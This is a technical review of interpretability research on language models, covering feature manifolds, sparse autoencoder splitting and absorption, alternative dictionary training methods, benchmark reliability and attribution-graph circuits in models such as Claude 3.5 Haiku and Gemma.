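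If two neighbouring latents can fire together, four are enough to reconstruct the whole circle exactly, so adding more would not reduce the error. An L1 penalty still favours closer spacing, as Dorrell's results predict, but going from 24 latents to infinitely many would reduce the total activity by only 0.6%.

### Circular weekdays and months

The idea that a loop could be a unit in its own right owes much to Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They allow a feature to have several coordinates instead of one intensity. Two ordinary features side by side also have two coordinates, so they needed a way to tell a pair from a single two-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

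- The parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The parts are never active together. Their example is breeds of dog, each with its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift does this. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, however the axes are rotated.

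Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into scores. One is the least information that the two parts share under any rotation. The other, the mixture index, is the largest share of inputs on which some coordinate of the feature is close to zero. If the seven days of the week had seven directions at right angles, the mixture index would be 6/7, since each direction is inactive on six days. If the days were at the corners of a regular heptagon, the index would be only 2/7, because no line passes through more than two corners. So the same seven days look like seven features in the first arrangement and a single feature in the second.

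To search for irreducible features, the researchers grouped latents with similar decoder directions. They expected a sparsity penalty to favour many closely spaced latents on a plane over two that would have to fire together. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century formed loops and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had loops for days and months.

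They then tested whether models use the loops, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. GPT-2 did no better than chance on either, so having a loop doesn't mean a model can calculate with it. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the loop and replaced everything outside the loop's plane with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation. When they moved the activation to arbitrary points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

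These experiments show that the plane contains the information the model needs, but seven fixed directions in that plane could also contain it. A smaller observation from Mistral is better evidence of continuity. The activation for "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than the activation for "Monday" does, and the one for "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday. Seven weekday features could represent these positions only if several of them can be partly active at once.

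Peng and colleagues are right that a few atomic features varying together could reconstruct such shapes. The GPT-2 loops also vary in strength, which makes them more like cones than flat circles, and three directions surrounding a cone can reproduce every point on it. But the same three directions would reconstruct the cone equally well if they were rotated around its axis. The uniqueness theorem would identify the right three only if each of them also occurred without the others, in varied combinations with unrelated atoms. If the three appear only in texts about weekdays, the activations provide no basis for choosing one set over another.

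### When a curve uses up the latents

A dictionary of fixed size has to divide its latents between common manifolds and rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of allocation. They assume that every latent serves just one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, although they note that absorption violates the first assumption. The expected loss is then

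$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where *pᵢ* is how often feature *i* is active, *nᵢ* is how many latents it gets, and *Lᵢ* is the loss that remains on it. The best dictionary gives each additional latent to whichever feature lowers this sum the most. If every feature is a single direction, it simply learns the *N* most common ones.

A manifold can keep taking up latents because each one added lowers its loss a little further. Suppose a circular feature is active on 10% of inputs and already has 24 latents, one of which fires at a time. Based on the errors calculated above, a 25th latent would lower the average squared error over all inputs by about 0.00004. The first latent for a discrete feature of strength 1 would lower the error by less than this if the feature appeared on fewer than about one input in 22,000. The dictionary would then divide the circle more finely and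 leave out the rarer feature.

In the general version of the model, the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature is proportional to *n*^−β. The outcome depends on whether α or β is larger.

- If β is larger, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary.
- If α is larger, it grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features.

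In one simulation with α at 0.5, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented just 3 million features, and the rest of the latents were used for the manifold.

Loss falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β, so the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell which of the two cases a dictionary is in.

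To find out how β depends on geometry, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds. On a circle of fixed radius, dictionaries with an L1 penalty covered it in ever shorter arcs, and the loss went on falling slightly for dozens of latents. High-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000, with β near 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. (Part of that low figure may come from the sparsity penalty, which more latents can't remove entirely.)

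When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis, so a circle would get about four. The researchers consider this the strongest argument against the damaging regime, because the loops in GPT-2 vary in strength in the same way.

Michaud and colleagues don't explain why varying strength stops the division, but the encoder is a likely cause. If a latent has a fixed threshold and fires within 22.5 degrees of its direction at radius 1, it fires within about 62 degrees at radius 2 and can't fire at all at radius 0.5. Such an encoder can't assign a narrow range of angles to one latent at every strength. They tested autoencoders with an L1 penalty and JumpReLU autoencoders, which both have fixed thresholds. A TopK autoencoder compares latents with one another instead, so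 it might keep dividing a manifold even when strengths vary.

Evidence from real dictionaries is limited. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, many would have a neighbour pointing almost the same way. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, few did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one examined, those neighbours never fired. This is evidence against extreme crowding but not moderate crowding, since 12 latents evenly spaced around a circle would have a cosine of only 0.87 between neighbours.

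Michaud and colleagues conclude that they can't tell which regime real dictionaries are in, because nobody knows α or β. They estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but this seems to be mistaken. They ranked latents by how often they fire and got slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. In their formula the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless regime. The estimate was speculative anyway, because splitting and absorption distort how often latents fire.

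### Nine manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how trained dictionaries handle manifolds in a language model. They recorded activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B while varying each of nine properties, using prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, colours a bowl-shaped surface and places a branching tree. They class the other five (temperature, age, formality, sentence length and political bias) as lines, though these lines can bend.

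They also moved activations along five of the manifolds in small steps. The model's most probable words changed in order, for instance from colder to warmer descriptions of the weather. This order shows that the model can use the arrangement. The smoothness of the change is less informative, because small changes in activations usually produce small changes in output probabilities.

The researchers distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold, and the dictionary uses the whole group at every point on the manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and few fire together. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges fire at once. Shattering and dilution are forms of tiling, in which latents act as local detectors and encode the position on the manifold by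 which of them fire and how strongly.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. With capture, the number of latents needed would equal the dimension of the space that contains the manifold, such as two for a circle, one for each axis. Instead, the explained variance, averaged over manifolds and autoencoders, kept rising well beyond that number before it levelled off, which they classify as dilution.

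The cause could be the number of latents allowed to be active at once. In a simulation with 48 known manifolds, the latents captured the manifolds best when about four were active per input. Having fewer active scattered the manifolds over unrelated groups of latents, and having more led to dilution. The Llama dictionaries with a fixed number of active latents used 64, 128 or 256 per token. A number that suits the text as a whole may be too high or too low for a particular manifold.

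Individual latents behaved like local detectors. On the days manifold, different latents responded most strongly in the regions for different days. The pattern was more complicated on the years manifold, where some latents fired on a particular final digit, once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. Ten latents for digits and one for each decade, about 30 in total, would be enough to identify any of the 199 years tested. This looks more like two properties combining than one curve cut into pieces.

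Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why retrained dictionaries disagree, because many different sets of latents can cover the same manifold. When they compared different autoencoders, decoder directions matched poorly, but the autoencoders arranged the points on a given manifold in much the same way. This fits the shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. The similar arrangement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because any dictionary that reconstructs a manifold accurately has to preserve its shape.

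### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison between separate latents and a curve. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Suppose lines can hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum." The word needs 10 characters, including its space and full stop, so the line should break. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out the character count itself.

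The researchers first searched the 10 million latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works on several layers at once. They found ten that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each fires over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen at higher counts. Usually two fire at once. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and to curve-detecting neurons in vision networks.

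They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. The ten latents reconstruct this curve well, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. Ten latents can cover 150 values because neighbouring latents fire at different strengths for the values in between, as in the circle example with two active latents.

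A probe for a single direction would have missed the curve, because it predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, which suggests that one direction is enough. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a straight line, however, the network would need very long activation vectors for the highest counts. A curve can keep the counts apart using vectors of similar length, and it needs far fewer dimensions than 150 perpendicular directions would.

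The curve also allows a simple comparison between the current count and the line width, which the model represents on a second curve. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates one curve against the other until each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so the match is strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. A full description of the comparison in terms of latents would have to list the interaction strength of every pair, such as the strong interaction between "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" and "this line has 35 to 50 so far".

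Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions, one using latents and the other a curve, as true, and call the extra length of the first a "complexity tax". When they replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for another count, this changed whether the model broke the line. Their interventions can't distinguish between the two descriptions, because that part of the activation contains both the curve and the directions of the latents.

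Nothing determines where latents should go on the circle, but on the counting curve, crosscoders of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues call this division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it, because counts can't go below zero. They take the consistency as evidence that the crowding Michaud and colleagues feared doesn't happen here. Some splitting did occur, with three latents covering counts of roughly 20 to 45. One fired at all line widths, another mainly in long lines, and the third mainly near the limit.

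Dictionaries of several sizes can therefore divide a continuous quantity in nearly the same way, even though its curve has no obvious breaks. This weakens Peng and colleagues' argument from persistent latents, because latents that tile a curve with fixed ends might persist too.

The findings seem to extend beyond Claude. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* used a similar setup on openly available models and found latents whose activity rises and then falls with position in the line. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents often missed their role in counting.

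### Where one manifold ends

Bhalla and colleagues propose treating geometric objects, rather than single directions, as the basic units of interpretability. In the cases above, the week would count as one unit whether a dictionary used four latents for it or forty, and the ten character-count latents would also count as one. A network could still have a definite list of features, though some of them would have several dimensions.

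It is hard to decide where one manifold stops and another starts. Character count and line width seem to be two features, because attention heads compare them. But the count can't exceed the width in properly wrapped text, so a strict test of statistical independence would not separate them. The latent that fires mainly in long lines depends on both. Years present the opposite problem, since they form a single helix but the final digit and the decade are nearly independent.

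The number of features can also depend on which texts a researcher uses. Latitude and longitude are independent for points chosen at random on a globe, but not for cities, because oceans exclude many combinations. A researcher could therefore find one irreducible feature using city names but two using random coordinates. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that in practice it measures a degree of reducibility, which may be subjective.

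Another criterion is to choose the units that give the shortest description of the activations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies this to vision models, using dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions. Three versions of the method described the activations more compactly than dictionaries of single directions. This gives a principled reason to group directions, since a block is justified only if it shortens the description. But the length of a description depends on how precisely it records each position, so the tolerated error that set the number of latents on the circle can still affect the result.

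A criterion based on how the network uses its activations would avoid some of these problems. For example, researchers could treat a curve as one unit if later layers apply the same operation all along it, as attention heads in Claude do when they rotate the counting curve. Engels and colleagues list as future work a related test of whether models use representations in ways that single directions can't explain. A criterion based on use would need its own threshold, because different heads may use different parts of a curve.

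### How common continuous features are

If manifolds are rare, a list of discrete features with a few exceptions could still be accurate. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found fewer interpretable examples of manifolds than they expected. They couldn't tell whether few exist, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method misses them.

Later work gives some support to the last explanation. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to bring together the latents for colours, days and temperature. Latents on opposite sides of a loop can point in very different directions. Measures of which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. Using one such measure without labels, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias,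 and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

More examples have appeared since 2024. Besides the counting curves, Gurnee and colleagues cite 2025 work by Alexander Modell and co-workers showing similar curves for colours, dates and years. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that the concepts it recovered in vision models typically have two to four dimensions, including one for faces in which the eyes and nose occupy different regions. This result is the broadest of these findings, but the method was designed to look for multi-dimensional units, and the result may not carry over to text.

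Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They chose the nine properties because each can vary continuously or has a known structure, so the nine can't show what share of a model's features form manifolds. Many properties in the dictionaries described earlier, such as a text being in French or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, have no obvious continuous range apart from their intensity. To estimate the share more fairly, researchers could take a random sample of latents, group those that fire together or exclude one another, and test how many groups form a curve or surface that later layers use.

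## Changing the training method

Splitting and absorption could come from the network or from the way researchers train dictionaries. Researchers can test this by keeping the activations fixed and changing the training. If either effect then disappears, the original training was at least part of its cause.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and their co-workers trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The latents have a fixed order, and the first 2,048 must reconstruct each activation on their own. So must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

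$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here *m* runs over the five sizes, and the reconstruction with subscript *m* uses only the first *m* latents. A latent has the same activation value in every reconstruction that includes it.

This raises the loss when a general latent fails to fire on an example it applies to. Suppose the network represents a labrador as the sum of two perpendicular directions, "dog" and "labrador", each with strength 1. In an ordinary dictionary, the "labrador" latent can absorb the "dog" direction without any loss of accuracy. Now suppose "dog" is among the first 2,048 latents of a Matryoshka dictionary and "labrador" is in the last group. Four of the five reconstructions then exclude the "labrador" latent. Each of these has a squared error of 1 if the "dog" latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, so absorption adds 4 to the loss on every labrador.

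The researchers compared their dictionaries with ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries of the same size, using the first-letter tests that Chanin and colleagues had developed. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The activations were the same, so the large difference in absorption must come from the training method. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and when the researchers fed the reconstructed activations back into Gemma, its predictions were about as good as with BatchTopK, at least at higher L0. Training took about 50% longer.

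As further evidence, absorption increased again when the researchers weighted the five errors more heavily toward the groups with more latents, which brings the loss closer to that of an ordinary dictionary.

They also followed individual latents in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A 25,000-latent Matryoshka dictionary had both a latent for "Lily" and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily".

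The protection against absorption works only if the general latent belongs to an earlier group than the specific one. The last group contains 53% of the dictionary, and nothing in the loss discourages absorption between two latents in that group. First letters are common properties, so their latents probably come early, and the first-letter test may miss absorption among latents for rarer properties.

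The absorption rate also counts only cases in which the general latent does not fire, so a latent that fires too often can score well. Nesting may encourage a different error, called hedging, because the first 2,048 latents form an undersized dictionary. In simulations, such dictionaries mix features that have no latent of their own into the latents they do have.

In models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers can list board features in advance, Matryoshka dictionaries matched those features no better than other kinds of dictionaries did.

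### Tied weights

Absorption requires a latent to use different vectors for reading the activation (its encoder) and writing to the reconstruction (its decoder). In Chanin and colleagues' four-feature simulation, for example, absorption changed only the encoder of the parent latent and only the decoder of the child latent.

Chanin and colleagues then tied the weights, so each latent had to use the same vector for reading and writing. The autoencoder recovered all four features. A parent latent that writes the parent's direction now also reads along it, so it gets the same value whether or not the child is present. An L1 penalty would still favour absorption, but the encoder can no longer switch off the parent latent just because the child appears.

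They repeated the test with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions have to overlap. Tied weights again gave the right latents, but the reconstruction was no longer perfect. When features overlap, reading one along its own direction also picks up the others. A separate reading vector could have avoided this.

Chanin and colleagues had not tried the method on a language model when they reported these results, and they expected it to increase reconstruction error there. The toy result shows that a freely trained encoder makes absorption possible, but not whether tying the weights would remove absorption in Gemma.

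### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary autoencoder calculates all its latents at once. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced this step with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one after another. For a fixed number of steps, it picks the decoder direction with the largest inner product with the part of the activation still unexplained, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

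$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_j \cdot r_t)\,d_j$$

Here *r* is the unexplained part and *d*ⱼ is the chosen unit-length direction. After each step, the new *r* is perpendicular to the direction just used. This suits a hierarchy in which parents and children have perpendicular directions but siblings may overlap. Earlier research had reported this arrangement in language models.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hierarchy of this kind, with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. The standard and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negatively related directions. Matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings didn't overlap too much.

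Hedging could explain the Matryoshka result. Suppose three children have directions at right angles to each other, and the parent latent includes a tenth of each direction. When one child is present, its latent has to add the missing nine tenths of that child's direction and subtract a tenth of each of the other two. Any two of the child latents then have a cosine similarity of about −0.2 instead of zero.

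Matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption either. If the dictionary contains "dog" and a merged "dog + labrador" latent, the algorithm can reconstruct an ordinary dog or a labrador exactly in a single step. In the simulation with 16,384 features, its latents matched the true features poorly even though it gave the best reconstruction. Its success on 20 concepts may therefore not extend to a layer with many features.

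Most of the tests on real networks used image models. At the same sparsity, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other methods in all four models tested. Costa and colleagues also examined CLIP, which represents images and captions in a shared space. Ordinary dictionaries mostly learned separate latents for images and text, while matching pursuit found more latents that responded to both. The number of units for a concept can therefore depend on how the encoder chooses them. Neither this result nor the higher explained variance shows which division CLIP uses.

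### Building in a hierarchy

Other designs specify the hierarchy directly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an autoencoder in which each high-level latent has its own small autoencoder. The small autoencoder for dog breeds runs only when the "dog" latent is active, so a "corgi" latent cannot fire without "dog".

Dorrell proved the reverse for an L1 penalty. One method excludes strict parents and children and the other guarantees them, so neither result is evidence about whether the network has them.

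*Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026) uses a looser design, in which more of the structure is learned from the data. Cao notes that researchers often identify a parent and child by checking that the child fires only when the parent does. This produces false pairs, because a very common latent may be active whenever an unrelated rare one is. *Tree SAE* adds a condition on how the two latents contribute to the reconstruction. Cao reports that the resulting dictionaries learn many more hierarchical pairs than existing ones, with competitive scores on several benchmarks. Some of the pairs that Peng and colleagues found in their largest Gemini dictionary may be false for the same reason, since they were found by looking for latents that fire together.

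These designs show that one dictionary can contain both broad and narrow latents with little loss of accuracy. Large dictionaries therefore don't have to lose broad latents, and when they do, it doesn't show that the network lacks broad features. But a method that builds in levels will produce levels whether or not the network has them, just as dividing a smooth range of temperatures into bands will produce bands.

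The Matryoshka experiments also give little reason to think that the levels are a property of Gemma. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tried three, five and ten nested dictionaries. Three gave more absorption than five, while ten gave slightly less but made the latents harder to interpret and the reconstructions less useful to Gemma. They chose five as a compromise and say the exact number isn't critical. In a separate test with smaller dictionaries, drawing the sizes at random during training worked almost as well as fixing them. If the network had sharp levels at particular sizes, one might expect the choice to matter more.

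Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own method. When siblings overlapped heavily in the simulation, matching pursuit eventually preserved the separation between levels but lost the true relations between siblings in doing so.

### Choosing the size with the shortest description

All these methods still require someone to choose the dictionary size. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits while keeping the reconstruction error within a set tolerance. This applies the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

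Imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to specify which latent it is and how strongly it fires. With *D* latents in the dictionary, naming one takes log₂ *D* bits. If each strength takes *B* bits, the cost of an activation is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits for each strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every activation that a text of 128 tokens could produce. Only one latent would be active, but naming it would take about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 for this case, apparently because they multiplied the two costs. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006, which is still more than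 1,405. (The comparison slightly favours the GPT-2 dictionary, which reconstructs only 93% of the variance.)

The formula also shows why the best dictionary size is finite. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active latent. For the GPT-2 dictionary, this is worthwhile only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or lower at the same reconstruction error. L0 can't fall below one, so further doublings eventually only increase the total number of bits.

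Ayonrinde and colleagues searched for the dictionary with the shortest description length using images of handwritten digits. Its latents represented pen strokes that several digits share. Larger dictionaries learned something close to whole digits, and smaller ones learned dots or diffuse patterns. They didn't run this search on a language model, so the method hasn't yet yielded a dictionary size for one. That size would also depend on how much reconstruction error the researcher chooses to tolerate.

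### Is the cheapest description the true one?

Some evidence suggests that description length can identify the right number of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite simulations by Bricken and co-workers in which a related measure changed direction at the correct dictionary size. But Ayonrinde and colleagues don't claim that the latents they find are the true factors, and their example of feature splitting shows why latents and true factors can differ.

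Suppose a network represents two features, each active on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three mutually exclusive latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". If each latent is encoded separately and we count only the bits needed to record which latents fire, two latents take fewer bits when the features are independent. Three take fewer once the features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, compared with 1% by chance. The network has two features in both cases, but the number of latents that takes the fewest bits depends on how often those features occur together in the text.

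It also depends on the code. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird, which is always an animal. The costs of saying which latents fire are then:

| Latents | How they are encoded | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "bird" | Separately | 1.008 |
| "bird" and "animal but not bird" | Separately | 0.896 |
| "animal" and "bird" | "bird" only if "animal" is active | 0.884 |
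| "bird" and "animal but not bird" | "animal but not bird" only if "bird" is inactive | 0.884 |

With separate encoding, the absorbed latents in the second row take fewer bits than the general and specific latents in the first. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend the hierarchical code in the third row, which takes even fewer. But an equally good code for the absorbed latents would take exactly the same number of bits, because both pairs carry the same information. Description length can distinguish the two pairs only through something else, such as the bits needed to encode the latents' strengths.

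### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Many comparisons between kinds of autoencoder rely on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. David Chanin audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two. Matryoshka dictionaries had shown a clear advantage on those two, among others.

One of the two tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender. In simulations, an ideal dictionary made of the true features scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The other test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off the latents for one profession leaves classifiers for other professions unaffected.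 At the standard setting, scores on this test had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the latents' directions matched the true features.

Tests of whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept were more reliable, but they can miss errors in the vectors that latents write. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma dictionary, so that latents wrote the wrong vectors, the average score on one such test fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. In the four-feature simulation, absorption left the child latent firing on the right inputs but with the wrong direction, and neither test would detect the wrong direction.

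The audit did not cover the absorption rate, because Chanin regards it as a check for one specific fault and not a measure of overall quality. The audit therefore neither confirms nor undermines the fall from 0.49 to 0.05. For the measures in its main comparison, differences of 0.004 to 0.086 were large enough to distinguish from the noise of a single evaluation. The fall in the absorption rate is far larger, although the noise in that measure might be different.

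Chanin's results give less support for using benchmarks to choose the number of levels. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in that number, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, including the standard version of spurious correlation removal, a different version scored best with each seed.

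## Circuits and interventions

Several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so reconstruction alone doesn't determine the units. The influences between units in a circuit might narrow the choice, because two equally accurate dictionaries can give different accounts of how one layer's activity produces the next. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and the strongest require an intervention, in which researchers change a feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

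Chris Olah and colleagues introduced circuits in 2020. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) summarises the definition from Olah's group as a graph whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Even the early circuits involved a choice about units. Olah and colleagues studied a vision network with neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. They treated the whole family as a single node, which was possible because each neuron's connections are roughly a rotated copy of the others'. The family can therefore count as one unit or as many, even though nobody disputes which neurons the network has.

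### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trace circuits in language models with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active latents. In the cross-layer version, a latent reads the input to one MLP layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later MLP layer. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.

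Replacing the MLP layers with these latents gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer network, the largest one agreed with the original about the most likely next token only half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each layer's output back in as a fixed error. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the influence of latent *s* on a later latent *t* is simply

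$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here *a* is the activation of the first latent, and *w* is the total weight of the paths from the first to the second. The influences on a latent add up to its input, so the graph accounts for all of the latent's activity. But it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another.

About a hundred latents are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The researchers remove nodes that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group related latents by hand into "supernodes".

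*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses such a graph to study how Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A group of latents for Dallas activates a group for Texas, which combines with a group for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group and activated latents for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

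The researchers chose the groups before they ran the test, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the result. The change in the answer is good evidence that Claude represents the state as an intermediate step. It doesn't show how many units represent Texas, because the researchers changed the whole group at once. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

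### Counting the nodes in one graph

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". Three latents are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three latents promote the same later nodes, so the researchers combine them into one group. The group for putting a D first in the acronym has six latents, and the group for putting an A second has one. These three groups would be ten nodes if each latent were counted separately.

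The size of a group also affects how important it seems. When the researchers reversed the activity of the single "A" latent, the answer barely changed, and they had to set it to minus five times its original activity to see an effect. They attribute this partly to the group's small size and partly to its indirect route to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues have no fixed rule for grouping latents and acknowledge that the process is somewhat subjective. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they sometimes combine latents that fire in similar contexts and sometimes ones with similar effects or connections. They tried clustering the latents automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one group includes a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name.

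Other choices change the count even before researchers group nodes by hand. For a similar acronym prompt, the graph has 236, 137, 55 or 27 nodes, depending on how much the researchers prune. The count also depends on the kind of transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to latents in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it also hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other, which may exist in the original model.

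Researchers can also merge the copies of a latent that appear at different positions. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for image-generating models, cutting a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to roughly a tenth as many. Merging preserves the total influence, but it can hide positions whose effects cancel out.

### Splitting in circuits

Ameisen and colleagues use supernodes partly as a workaround for feature splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and the latents in larger transcoders were less general. They also describe absorption, as when a latent represents US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Smaller transcoders might have fewer of these problems but would capture less of the computation. The researchers suspect that useful concepts exist at several levels, so they recommend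 methods that can represent multiple levels at once.

The "during" result is only weak evidence that Claude lacks a single "during" unit. A standard language model scores each possible next token with one vector, so all contexts for "during" must eventually contribute to the same score. The latents may differ because they represent different reasons for choosing the word.

In arithmetic, the form of the computation limits the possible units more firmly. A latent fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a latent reads the two numbers in an addition separately and fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The weighted sums for these two additions have the same combined total as before, so at least one must also exceed the threshold. A latent of this kind therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, because it also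 fires on a sum of 4 or 6.

The same limit applies to the model's own neurons, so the model needs intermediate units. In Claude's graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promote latents for sums ending in 5. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed Claude's answer from 95 to 98, so Claude seems to compute the final digit partly separately from the rough size of the sum. The threshold argument rules out some candidate units, but it doesn't determine how many intermediate units there are.

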